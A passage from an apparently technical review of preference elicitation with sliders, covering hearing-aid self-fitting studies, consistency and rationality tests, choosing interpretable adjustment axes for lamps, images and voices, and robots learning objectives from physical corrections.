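The ends of a slider cause a different bias. If a person's favourite setting is at the top end, they can only err downwards, so answers that would otherwise have a scatter of 0.1 are about 0.08 too low on average. Stretching the slider, as Koyama and colleagues do, helps when there are usable settings beyond the end, but not when the lamp is already at full brightness.

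### One knob for six hearing-aid settings

Harrison and colleagues and Mikkola and colleagues both think people may find it easier to judge one dimension at a time than several at once. Yun, Shen and Zhang (2022) compared the two kinds of adjustment in *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*. A hearing aid amplifies each frequency band by its own amount, called the gain. Listeners turned a single knob until continuous speech sounded best. In one procedure the knob changed the gain in all six bands in a random combination, and in the other it mainly changed the gain in one band.

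Each run started from random gains between −30 and 30 decibels (dB) and had 50 adjustments, each lasting 5 to 15 seconds. The estimate of the person's favourite setting was the average of the last 40 settings. In simulations, this average was more accurate than the final setting alone.

Ten young adults with normal hearing did both procedures twice, at least a week apart. With each procedure, a listener's two estimates differed by more than 10 dB on average. The difference between the procedures was not significant (p = 0.12), but with only ten listeners the study could easily have missed a real difference. Another ten listeners repeated the procedure with all six bands in a single session, and their estimates were slightly closer together.

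The random start may explain much of the disagreement. In the published formula, the changes to the six bands always add up to zero, which limits changes in loudness. The listener therefore cannot alter the average gain, which each run sets at random. By an independent calculation, this alone would make two runs differ by about 10 dB. Yet Yun and colleagues report that their simulated estimates came close to the true favourites, which a fixed average would usually prevent. They may have corrected for it in a step that the formula leaves out. Until that is clear, the 10 dB difference is weak evidence of how consistent people's preferences are.

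### Asking the same question twice

Repeating questions helps to find careless answers. Koyama and colleagues repeated questions with the slider reversed, which reveals workers who always drag to the right, because their two answers then stand for opposite settings. This doesn't reveal workers who always stop in the middle, since the middle is the same setting in both directions.

To encourage careful answers, Harrison and colleagues repeated four to eight of each person's earlier questions at the end of most experiments. The more closely the new answers correlated with the old ones, the larger the person's bonus, up to one dollar. The researchers told people they would receive a bonus for quality but not how it would be measured, so that people would not try to game it.

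The correlation between repeated answers also depends on which questions are repeated. If people's answers have a scatter of 0.1 and the best positions are spread evenly over the slider, the expected correlation is about 0.89. If the best positions differ by only as much as the scatter, it is 0.5, even though people are just as careful. The distance between repeated answers, which Koyama and colleagues used, is a better measure of care, although a person with a weak preference will still look careless.

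### People with no preference

Some people give scattered answers because no point on the slider seems better to them than any other. Mikkola and colleagues treat this as a form of bounded rationality, meaning that people's answers reflect their preferences only as far as their information and mental abilities allow. Formally, the best point on the line may not be unique, may vary at random, or may not exist.

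The formulas support the paper's view that the model will stay uncertain about a setting the person doesn't care about. Scattered answers produce a nearly flat utility. Where the utilities are equal, the likelihood penalty has no curvature, so the approximate posterior stays as wide as the prior. But the model is just as uncertain about a setting the system has never asked about, so the system may keep asking about one that doesn't matter to the person.

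An "I do not know" button would help avoid this. Ou and colleagues included one in all six interfaces of their study, which they wrote up in 2022 and posted in October 2026. They kept 360 of 635 participants after checking data quality. Their sliders collected ratings, so the results apply only indirectly to projective queries.

When people ranked text summaries, they chose "I don't know" about six times as often if the interface did not allow ties, according to the fitted model. Many of those answers were probably ties that people could not report otherwise. In the photo task, the difference was smaller and unclear. With rating sliders, people used the middle position about as often as the "I don't know" button. Ou and colleagues take this as support for treating the two alike, but the statistical evidence is inconclusive.

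People did not find the button very useful. Its average helpfulness score was between 22 and 47 out of 100 for the five interfaces that showed more than one option. The optimizers for comparisons and rankings discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so the study doesn't show whether using them would improve the search. Ou and colleagues suggest that a system could avoid regions where people give these answers, or explore them further to encourage creativity.

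People often have no preference when the options differ only slightly. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021) report in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* that, in earlier tests with short sentences, the change in gain needed for a consistent preference was much larger than typical adjustments in practice. In their new study, they played longer stretches of speech and let people answer "no different". Longer experience doesn't always produce a preference. In *Hearing Aid Amplification Schemes Adjusted to Tinnitus Pitch*, 5 of 18 participants still preferred none of the three settings at the end of the trial.

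A person using a slider has to choose a single position even if they cannot tell 0.5 from 0.7. A system could instead let them mark a range of positions they find equally good. This would distinguish a weak preference from a careless answer about a strong one.

### Preferences that drift

A favourite may also change while the system is learning it. Ou and colleagues point out that people may revise their objective during a search, whereas preferential Bayesian optimization assumes a fixed one. Hearing aid users' preferences may change over a longer period. *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time* cites research showing that new users often prefer lower gain than experienced users and need time to get used to amplified sound. *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* suggests raising the gain gradually in response to feedback. A system that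 learned a user's preferences in the first week and then stopped asking might leave the gain permanently too low.

When a person's preference drifts, the model's estimate depends on its likelihood. Suppose someone's favourite brightness is 0.4 for the first ten answers and 0.6 afterwards, and the model allows only symmetric utilities with a single peak. With the noise-free projective likelihood, the estimate behaves like a median, staying at 0.4 until the new answers outnumber the old ones and then switching to 0.6. A softmax model with a quadratic utility averages the answers, so its estimate is 0.5 after ten of each. Giving older answers less weight would make both estimates follow the change sooner, but it would also discard good information from people whose preferences are stable.

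Repeating an early question at the end can reveal drift. If answers have a scatter of 0.05, a shift of 0.2 between the two answers is nearly three standard errors. But a consistency bonus like the one above would penalise the person for drifting, as though they had been careless.

Seeing many similar examples could also shift a person's preferences. Harrison and colleagues tested this by rerunning the speech study with a different person at each step. The features and ratings were much the same as when one person completed a whole chain, so repeated exposure within a session seems to have had little effect.

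### Whether the answers fit any utility

Economists can test whether a person's choices could come from some utility function. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, had 1,182 people divide points between a blue and a red account. A computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. In each of 25 rounds, people chose a point on a line that showed the possible divisions, with the pointer starting at a random position. These were oblique queries about money rather than light, since more blue points always meant fewer red ones, at a rate that changed from round to round.

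Suppose one line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points, and a person picks 20 blue and 40 red. On another line, from 50 blue to 100 red, they pick 40 blue and 20 red. The first line also included 40 blue and 30 red, which has more red than their second choice and the same blue. The second line included 30 blue and 40 red, which has more blue than their first choice and the same red. If more points are always better, each choice would need a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

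The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that when a set of choices contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other choices, some increasing utility function explains all of them. Afriat also proposed measuring how serious the contradictions are by the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that no contradictions remain. A score of 1 means that there were none in the original choices, and the two choices above score 0.8.

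The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people who chose at random, all of whom contradicted themselves. Most real people's choices were therefore far from random, but only 22.8% of people had no contradictions, meaning that a utility function fitted their choices exactly. In all, 45.2% scored above 0.95, which some economists treat as close enough to consistent.

These results suggest that a utility function with random errors is a reasonable model for most people, though it does not fit everyone equally well. Choi and colleagues note that a single large contradiction can lower a person's consistency score a lot, so a low score may come from one mistake. Scores varied widely within and between social groups. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, but this does not show that consistency makes people richer.

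Sliders for light or colour are harder to test this way, because more is not always better. Without the assumption that it is, exact answers on two different lines can never contradict each other, since the lines meet in at most one point. A contradiction needs at least three oblique lines that form a triangle. The person would have to choose exactly corner A over B on one side, B over C on the next and C over A on the last. With coordinate queries on two settings, a contradiction needs four lines that form a rectangle. Scattered answers would almost never land on the corners by chance.

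A system could instead check directly by asking the person, after a few slider questions, to compare three of their chosen settings in pairs. If their preferences formed a cycle, the system would repeat the comparisons. A cycle that persisted would be evidence against any fixed utility, while one that disappeared would more likely be scatter.

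## Which dimensions the person is asked to adjust

Whether two settings interact depends on what the sliders control. Instead of a slider for brightness and one for warmth, a lamp could have one that raises both together and one that makes the light cooler as it gets brighter. Both pairs can produce the same range of light, but a person may need only two answers with one pair and have to switch back and forth between the sliders many times with the other. The lamp calculations below do not come from the published papers.

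### Turning the axes

Take the person who cares equally about brightness and warmth, whose matrix A has off-diagonal entries of −0.8 and whose favourite is (0.6, 0.4). Let s be brightness plus warmth minus 1, and t brightness minus warmth minus 0.2, so that both are zero at the favourite. The quadratic utility then becomes

f = −0.05s² − 0.45t².

No term contains both s and t, so the best sum doesn't depend on the difference, or vice versa. From (0.3, 0.9), the person moves the sum slider and stops at (0.2, 0.8), then moves the difference slider and stops at (0.6, 0.4). If the system asks about the sum first, two exact answers are enough to find the favourite from any starting point. If it asks about the difference first, the slider can reach the end of its range before the best difference when both settings start very low or very high. With the original sliders, reducing the error tenfold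 took 12 questions.

The same change of sliders also solves the problem of the sharp ridge, because the ridge's formula has one term for the difference and one for the sum. In the example with two favourites, the change puts the dim warm light and the bright cool one on the same slider.

For a quadratic utility, sliders that do not interact always exist. Two directions ξ₁ and ξ₂ do not interact if ξ₁ᵀAξ₂ = 0. The eigenvectors of A satisfy this condition and are perpendicular to each other, but the directions do not have to be perpendicular. For example, the person could keep the ordinary brightness slider if the warmth slider also raised brightness by 0.8 for each unit of warmth.

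The right axes are hard to choose because they vary from person to person. The table gives the interaction strength ρ for the four people whose favourite setting is (0.6, 0.4).

| Preference | A₁₁, A₂₂, A₁₂ | Brightness and warmth sliders | Sum and difference sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, equal importance | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No interaction, warmth matters more | 1, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
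| Interaction, equal importance | 1, 1, −0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Interaction, warmth matters more | 1, 4, −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Sum and difference sliders help the third person, but they create an interaction for the second person and strengthen the one the fourth person already has. The fourth person needs one slider that raises warmth by 0.25 for each unit of brightness, and another at right angles to it. The system can't choose these sliders until it has asked enough questions to learn how the person's settings interact.

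Approximate axes still help. If the system's axes are 10 degrees off the third person's, the interaction strength is 0.41, and one cycle of two exact answers reduces the error to 17%, compared with 64% for the original sliders. But if the utility is not quadratic, the best axes can change from place to place. No fixed pair works all the way along a curved valley like the Rosenbrock function's.

The right axes may also mean nothing to the person. In a photo editor, one axis might raise contrast a little, lower saturation a lot and shift three colour balances. People can pick the best picture on a slider for that axis, but they cannot guess which way to move it, so they have to search the whole line.

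### Axes from a generative model

Some things have no obvious sliders. A speech synthesiser, for example, may represent a voice by hundreds of numbers, none of which has a name. One way to get sliders is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of examples varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on.

In 2022, van Rijn and colleagues used this method to let people create a voice to suit a face. They started with recordings of 45,825 speakers, which a speaker-recognition network turned into lists of numbers. The first ten principal components of these numbers became the sliders. Early trials suggested that people could make sense of them. The second, for example, strongly affected whether a voice sounded male or female. But the ten components covered only 25.4% of the variation between speakers, so the sliders could not change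 most of the differences between voices.

The 24 faces each appeared in five versions: a photograph, a cartoon and three painted portraits. That made 120 chains, which 180 people worked on for 48 hours, and 99 of the chains reached the full 22 steps. Each step used three answers, so a finished voice took 66. Another 110 people then rated how well the voices matched the moving faces. For the photographs, the average rating rose from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 5, while the cartoons and portraits improved less.

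The voices moved closer to the real speakers' voices during the first ten steps, which is one pass through the sliders, and the distance changed little after that. One would expect this if the components interacted only weakly. The evidence is indirect, however, because people were trying to match a voice to a face and had never heard the real speaker. The study also did not compare principal components with other axes, so it does not show that they were a good choice.

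There is no general reason for the principal components of the examples to be the right axes. They are uncorrelated across the examples, but a person's preferences may still link them. If a catalogue contained equal numbers of lamps at every combination of brightness and warmth, the two would be uncorrelated, yet the third person in the table would still need sliders for their sum and difference. The principal components of that person's own answers would be more useful. With softmax answers, a long chain of coordinate queries spreads out most along the sum and least along the difference, so its principal components are the right axes. But collecting a long chain from one person would take many questions, which the method is meant to avoid.

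Newer image tools try to find axes that people can understand. *SliderSpace* (2025) takes the range of pictures that an image generator can produce for one prompt, describes them with CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, and extracts the principal components of those descriptions. It then trains a small add-on to the generator for each component, and a slider sets the add-on's strength. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which surveys 51 systems, writes both this kind of slider and the older kind as a starting point plus s times a fixed direction, which is the line of a projective query. The line runs through the numbers that describe a picture's style in the older GANSlider, and through the model's weights in SliderSpace.

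*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) adapts the chain method of Harrison and colleagues to AI models. It uses SliderSpace axes instead of the kind of components in their face study, because many of those components mixed several features. SliderSpace makes its directions perpendicular, which is presented as a guarantee that each slider captures a distinct kind of variation. But perpendicular directions, such as brightness and warmth, can still interact in a person's preferences.

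Users sometimes find such sliders unclear. In a study for *LatentGandr* (2026), people tried to reproduce a target picture with GANSlider and with a newer interface. In both, they found it slightly unclear which features each slider controlled. A few said that the sliders became harder to interpret further down the list and that some had overlapping effects. *PolyGandr* (2026) instead lets users build directions from examples they choose, so each direction means something to the user who built it. *DimSteer* (2026) applies automatically discovered sliders to writing style and compares them with typed instructions in a study.

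Work on voices has moved towards named axes. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) uses two, arousal (how excited a voice sounds) and valence (how pleasant the emotion is). A listener reacts to a series of samples of an emotion, such as sadness, and the system learns where that emotion lies on the two axes for that listener. In *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), a written description sets a synthetic voice's pitch, speed, timbre, expression, accent and delivery. Only 50 of the 120 voices made this way passed a filter for sounding different enough from each other, so giving a setting a name people understand doesn't guarantee that it changes the sound much.

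### Sliders with even steps

A slider can follow a sensible direction and still be hard to use if the picture barely changes over half its length and then changes all at once. Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, require the visible change to grow in proportion to the slider. If D measures how different two pictures look, x₀ is the original, x₁ the fully edited picture and xₛ the picture at position s, then

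D(x₀, xₛ) = s · D(x₀, x₁).

The user supplies a picture and an instruction such as "turn the scene into modelling clay", and gets a slider from no change to the full edit. First, a small add-on to an existing image editor learns from 300 photographs to produce intermediate pictures at the right distances from both ends. The system then measures how quickly the edit progresses for each new picture and spaces the slider positions accordingly. Both stages are necessary because respacing cannot repair a slider on which the edit partly reverses. When Serrano-Lozano and colleagues respaced an earlier method's slider, its steps became more even but the measured reversals rose by 34%.

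They tested seven methods on 300 edits and had 25 people compare 881 pairs of sliders. UniSlider won an estimated 83% of comparisons, both for overall quality and for how evenly it spread the change. The next best methods won 61% and 62%. UniSlider was barely ahead of FlowSlider on the numerical measure of evenness (0.652 against 0.675, where lower is better), but people preferred FlowSlider for evenness only 27% of the time. The measure evidently doesn't capture everything people notice, perhaps including the reversals, which were about ten times as large in FlowSlider.

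Slider answers would be easier to model if equal steps produced equal visible changes. Suppose the visible change grows with the cube of the slider position, and a person can place the visible change to within 0.05. Their answers would then have a scatter in slider position of about 0.08 where a tenth of the change has happened, and about 0.02 where nine tenths has. A model with one noise scale would give too much weight to the first answer and too little to the second. If the visible change grew evenly along the slider, both would have a scatter of 0.05. The Gaussian process also assumes that equal distances matter equally, which is more plausible if they look equal.

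However, respacing a slider does not change its direction. If the best warmth depends on brightness, it still does after both sliders have even steps. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues combined two edits in a grid, one of a car's appearance and one of the whole scene's style, and found that neither edit disturbed the other much in the picture. A person's favourite version of the car could still change with the style. Their study asked people to judge the sliders but did not test whether people found better pictures with them.

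### Planes from earlier users

If many people have adjusted similar pictures before, their answers can suggest which directions are worth showing. Meta-PO, the method introduced in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, keeps a separate Gaussian process for each earlier session and uses them to build the planes of Sequential Gallery for a new user. Each round works as follows:

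1. The best picture so far is the centre of the plane.
2. The system weights each earlier model by how often it agrees with the new user's model about which of two pictures is better.
3. The point with the highest weighted expected improvement becomes one corner.
4. The system simulates an answer about that corner, updates the models, and chooses the next corner by what would then be most useful.
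5. Mirror images of these two corners on the other side of the centre complete the plane.

The earlier models guide the first rounds, and the new user's own model guides the later ones. With the paper's formula and settings, the earlier models' influence would stop abruptly after the third round, although the text describes a gradual decline.

The main study had 36 people in three groups of 12. Each person adjusted 12 colour settings to give 16 landscape pictures a certain look, with 15 rounds per picture. The first group worked without earlier models, and its sessions then supplied the models for the other two groups.

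| Group | Trials with a satisfactory result | Average rounds until satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier models | 77% | 9.54 |
| Models from the same themes, such as "warm" | 97% | 5.86 |
| Models from other themes | 96% | 7.41 |

The averages leave out trials in which the person was never satisfied, which makes the first group's result look better than it was. If those trials count as 15 rounds, the averages become about 10.8, 6.1 and 7.7. All three groups used the simulated answer in step 4, so that step does not explain the difference. The third group worked on different themes, such as "vintage", which may have been easier or harder than the first group's, so the comparison between the first two groups is more reliable.

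In a smaller study, ten people used virtual reality to adjust the position, colour and strength of a light in a living room, seven settings in all. People without earlier models needed 6.85 rounds on average, while people with earlier models averaged 4.05 rounds for the same themes and 5.33 for new ones. The study was too small for statistical tests.

These planes point towards settings that earlier users liked, rather than along directions that avoid interactions. They still help with interactions, because a person searching a plane can move along two directions at once. The approach depends on finding earlier users with similar tastes. The paper warns that models of warm looks could mislead someone who wants a cold one, and leaves detecting such cases to future work.

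### Sliders that measure distance

A slider can also help find the axes themselves if the system asks a different question. In *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning*, Xu, McRae and colleagues (2023) show the person a reference item and let them move away from it along a line. The person stops where the item no longer seems similar to the reference, rather than at the point they like best. On a line of fruit pictures, for example, they would stop where an apple starts to look like a pear.

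The model assumes that the squared difference between two items x and x′ is (x − x′)ᵀΣ(x − x′), where Σ is an unknown matrix, and that the person stops when it reaches a threshold y. If the line has direction a and the person stops after a distance γ, then

γ² aᵀΣa = y, so aᵀΣa = y/γ².

Each answer measures how quickly the item changes in one direction. Suppose Σ for the lamp is the third person's matrix and y is 0.09. The person stops after 0.3 whether only brightness or only warmth changes, so both diagonal entries are 1. On the line that raises both equally, they stop after 0.474, so aᵀΣa = 0.4. Since this equals 1 + 1 + 2Σ₁₂, the off-diagonal entry is −0.8. Three exact answers therefore determine the whole matrix and its sum and difference axes. Six dimensions would take 21 answers.

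Xu and colleagues simulated a 50-dimensional matrix of rank 10, so only ten independent directions affect how similar items seem. Such a matrix has 455 free numbers. With error-free answers, about 600 slider questions reduced the estimation error to 0.2 relative to the size of the matrix. Comparisons and rankings took at least 1,000 questions, even though each ranking requires more than one judgement.

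Real answers would contain errors, and people would find it harder to say where the item stops being similar when it changes slowly along a direction. These errors bias the usual estimation methods because the system estimates Σ from quantities that include the answers. Xu and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging repeated answers. They also cap very large answers so that a few don't dominate the estimate, although the cap adds some bias. According to their error bounds, halving the estimation error takes four times as many answers if the noise is low and eight times as many if it is high.

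A similarity matrix does not measure preference, however, because someone may easily see a change in warmth without caring about it. Once the system has found the favourite, it could measure preference by starting there and asking the person to move each slider until the light becomes clearly worse. If "clearly worse" means a loss of 0.02, the second person in the table would stop after 0.2 on the brightness slider and 0.1 on the warmth slider. This would show that warmth matters four times as much as brightness, which exact projective answers on these two sliders cannot show. The result could help to choose a substitute when the favourite is unavailable, or provide better sliders for the person's next lamp.

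### A push that changes several things

With a slider, the system decides which dimension changes. A person who pushes a robot arm chooses the dimension themselves, but often changes more than they intended. For example, someone who pushes the arm to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) studied how a robot should learn from such pushes, extending work the group published in 2017 and 2018. The robot scores a planned movement by multiplying each of its features, such as height above the table and the angle of the cup, by a weight and adding the results. When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned movement in the direction of the push and treats the result as the movement the person wanted.

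The all-at-once rule then updates every weight:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the wanted movement − features of the planned movement),

where α is the learning rate. If a push changes the table feature by 0.30 and the cup feature by 0.12, and α is 0.5, the weights change by 0.15 and 0.06. The robot has learned something about the cup even if the tilt was an accident.

In the one-at-a-time rule, Losey and colleagues assume that each push has a single purpose and try to identify it. For each feature, they consider how the robot's best movement would change if only that feature's weight changed, which may affect other features too. They then look for the feature whose predicted pattern of changes best fits the push. Because these patterns take too long to compute during a movement, they assume that each weight affects mainly its own feature. The rule then updates only the weight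 of the feature that changed most. In the example, the table weight changes by 0.15 and the cup weight stays the same.

The shortcut assumes that the features do not interact, so it can pick the wrong one. For example, if carrying the cup lower also brings it closer to the person, the predicted pattern for the table weight might be 1 for the table feature and 0.8 for closeness, while the pattern for the closeness weight might be 0.1 for the table feature and 1 for closeness. A push that changes the table feature by 0.20 and closeness by 0.25 fits the table pattern better (0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, against 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.27). The shortcut would still update the closeness weight, because 0.25 is larger than 0.20.

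Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in 100 simulations of a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by mistake. The all-at-once robot needed corrections on an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two rules performed identically.

Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. In one task, only the weight for the table was wrong, and in the other, the weights for both the table and the cup were wrong. The researchers told people which rule the robot was using and showed them the movement to aim for.

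| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match of learned and correct weights | No significant difference | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup angle in the learned movement | One at a time better (p < 0.01 over both tasks) | One at a time better |
| Table distance in the learned movement | All at once better (p < 0.001) | One at a time better (p < 0.0001) |
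| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time (p < 0.0001 over both tasks) | Fewer with one at a time |

People also felt that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better and that they had to undo fewer mistakes. But they did not use significantly less time or force to correct it, and its movements during the task were about equally good overall.

Surprisingly, the one-at-a-time rule did worse on table distance when that was the only thing to correct. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The rule would then have used those pushes to update the cup and discarded what they showed about the table.

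The rule also discards information when a person wants two changes at once. If every push changes the table feature by 0.30 and the cup feature by 0.12, and both changes are intentional, the robot never learns about the cup, even if the person repeats the push many times. The person would have to make a separate push that mainly changes the cup's angle. The all-at-once rule would learn both weights in the right proportion.

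Neither rule can learn an interaction between features. Someone may not mind a tilted cup close to the table but object to one high above it. A weighted sum gives tilt the same weight at every height, so the robot would need a separate feature that combines them, such as height multiplied by tilt.

### Corrections that belong together

Sometimes a person has to make one thing temporarily worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the shape of the bag does not matter.

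This resembles the sharp ridge, where changing either slider alone made the light worse. A person who always chose the best position for one arm while keeping the other still might never start moving the bag. The people in the experiment could move it because they planned both pushes together.

Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence of pushes. For each possible set of weights, they add up the scores of the movements after each push, counting the earlier ones less, and subtract a penalty for effort. They then compare this total with the highest total that any sequence of the same length could have achieved under those weights. A set of weights is likely if the person's total comes close to that maximum.

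Nine people corrected the arms five times each, and the robot had to identify the right set of weights out of three.

| What the robot learned from | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 37 of 45 | 82% |
| Only the final movement | 24 of 45 | 53% |
| Each push separately | 14 of 45 | 31% |

Learning from each push separately was no better than guessing. Learning from only the final movement was not enough either, because people could not fully correct both arms. In an online simulation with 15 other people, using only the final movement worked about as well as using the whole sequence when people corrected one robot, but much worse when they corrected two. The advantage of sequences therefore seems to depend on how closely the corrections are linked. As with the cup, the researchers decided which result was correct, so both studies measure how well people can communicate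 a given goal, not how well a robot learns their own preferences.

A projective system could use the same idea for sliders by telling the person that a second slider will follow, letting them choose a brightness with that in mind, and interpreting the two answers together. But people would have to imagine lighting they had not yet seen, and for two sliders it would be easier to show them a plane.

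### Saying which dimension is meant

Recent robots often ask for words as well as pushes. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a push with a spoken or written comment, which a language model interprets. In one test, people wanted both to avoid an obstacle and to make progress towards a target, and a push affected both. The average squared error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and language. Language alone did just as well, at 0.043, but the language model also received a description of the push. The result suggests that a few words can settle which feature a person meant, whereas a robot using the one-at-a-time rule has to guess.

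*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) examines another source of information, the moment a person decides to step in. It also describes an older problem, that a correction can concern something the robot has no feature for, which makes any update to the existing weights misleading. An earlier remedy was to give a correction less influence when none of the robot's current explanations fitted it well.

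Losey and colleagues likewise assumed that the robot already had the right features, and their robots had only two or three. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people change the list of features by talking to the robot. A language model turns each comment into an edit that adds a missing feature, makes a narrow one more general, or hides an irrelevant one. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. According to the paper, methods that can only add features end up with lists that are too long or too specific, especially after several comments.

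The same approach could work for a lamp or a photo filter. A person who keeps moving both the brightness and warmth sliders might say that the light should be "cosier", and the system could offer a slider that dims and warms the light together. The person's next few answers would show whether the new slider removed the interaction between brightness and warmth or only had a clearer label.
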